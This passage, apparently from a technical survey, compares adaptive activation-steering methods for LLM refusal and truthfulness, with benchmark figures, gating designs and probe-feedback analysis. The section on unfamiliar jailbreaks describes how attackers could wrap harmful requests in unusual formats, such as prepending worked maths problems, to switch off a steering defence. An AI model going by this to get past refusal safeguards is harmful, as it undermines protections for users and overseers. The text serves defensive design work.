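| SphericalSteer (a rotation of varying size) | 63.5 / 1.0 / 45.5 | 61.7 / 47.3 / 61.6 |
| COBRAS | 68.1 / 1.3 / 48.5 | 63.6 / 47.7 / 61.6 |

Without a gate, the variable-strength methods damaged maths performance at least as much as the fixed vector did. The gate removed nearly all the damage for every method but lowered TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points. COBRAS with its own support gate scored 64.8 / 48.6 / 61.6. A similar gate might also reduce the MMLU losses that AdaSteer and AlphaSteer had in PatchBench. But the maths and MMLU prompts contained worked examples and the TruthfulQA prompts did not, so the gate may have partly detected the format. On two sets of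 trivia questions in the TruthfulQA format, the support gate still let through 31% and 50% of the steering in Llama.

In Llama, replacing the alignment coefficient with a constant that matched the average step lowered the TruthfulQA score from 63.6% to 50.4%, mainly because the answers became less informative. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a constant scored higher than the usual setting (71.2% against 68.4%), but that test also changed the average strength.

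The nearest-neighbour gate is almost a switch, since a prompt 1% closer than the reference distance gets 88% of the steering and one 1% further away gets 12%. Raising the percentile for d_ref from 98 to 99.5 cut Llama's maths accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%. In Mistral 7B, the same change did not affect maths accuracy and raised the TruthfulQA score from 42.7% to 59.5%, so no single setting suited both models. The support gate was less sensitive to its setting, and raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 lowered Llama's maths accuracy from 49.7% to 43.6%.

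### Which default is safer for an unfamiliar jailbreak?

Dalili and colleagues leave unfamiliar inputs unsteered by default. This does no harm on an unfamiliar maths problem, because the unsteered model already handles it well. They did not test jailbreaks, where the same default would remove the steering defence and leave the model relying on the training that the jailbreak was written to defeat.

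The better default depends on how many unfamiliar prompts are harmful. Suppose steering raises refusal from 20% to 80% on the harmful ones and from 1% to 40% on the harmless ones. If a share q of unfamiliar prompts is harmful, then with the earlier losses of 9 and 1, steering reduces the expected loss on harmful prompts by 9 × 0.6 × q and increases it on harmless ones by 0.39 × (1 − q). Steering is worthwhile when q is above about 7%. In ordinary traffic, most unfamiliar prompts are probably odd formats, rare languages or long documents, and q would be well below that.

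But attackers can change q. If an unusual format turns steering off, they have a reason to put harmful requests in that format, and adding five worked maths problems before the request might be enough to turn it off. Attackers could then target the gate's threshold as well as the harm score.

A safer design for refusal would measure familiarity against harmless prompts only. Steering would drop to zero near known harmless prompts, follow the harm score near known harmful ones, and use a moderate fixed strength for prompts that resemble neither. AlphaSteer is closer to this design, since it protects only the directions that its harmless prompts use. This design would also steer unusual harmless prompts, so the harmless reference set should include worked examples, code, many languages and legitimate questions about dangerous topics. As the set covers more kinds of harmless prompt, a larger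 share of the remaining unfamiliar prompts will be harmful, which strengthens the case for steering them.

### Scores read after steering has begun

Steering can itself make the score wrong. Developers usually fit a probe on unsteered activations, but if the software steers at layer 10 and reads a score at layer 20, the steering has already changed the activation that the probe reads. Bajwa and Poesio's results suggest that steering at an earlier layer than the probe could be common. High-stakes situations were easiest to detect at layer 20 and sycophancy at layer 19, while steering worked best at layers 6 to 10 for both. Deception was the only case where the best detection layer, 12, fell inside the best steering block, 11 to 15. They did not use the scores to set steering strengths, so they did not measure how much steering would have changed the scores.

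Errors can build up when every layer sets its own strength, as in DSAS and CLAS. Suppose each layer steers with strength k times its score, and each unit of strength raises the next layer's score by c. The score is then multiplied by 1 + ck at each layer. If ck = 0.1, the score is 6.7 times as large after 20 layers, and so is any error in the first layer's score. If ck = −0.1, both shrink to 12% of their original size.

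The sign of the feedback c depends on the probe and the vector. Under a shortfall rule it is negative, because each push towards refusal reduces the remaining shortfall. With a harm probe and a refusal vector, it is positive wherever the two directions overlap, as they do around layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. There, a slightly high score on a harmless prompt could grow until every later layer steers at its upper bound.

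One way to avoid the problem is to run the prompt once without steering, store all the scores, and then run it again with the strengths fixed. AdaSteer needs this extra pass anyway. COBRAS avoids the extra pass by reading and steering at the same layer. It computes s before moving the activation and keeps one value of g for the whole reply. It recomputes s for later tokens, but steering can affect the new s only through the text already written.

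A developer who wants a separate score at each layer can instead fit the probes in order, each on activations already steered at the earlier layers. Each probe is then fitted to the inputs it will get in use, but only at the steering strengths used for fitting. Raising the overall strength later, for instance to make the model stricter, would change those inputs and require refitting every probe after the first steered layer.
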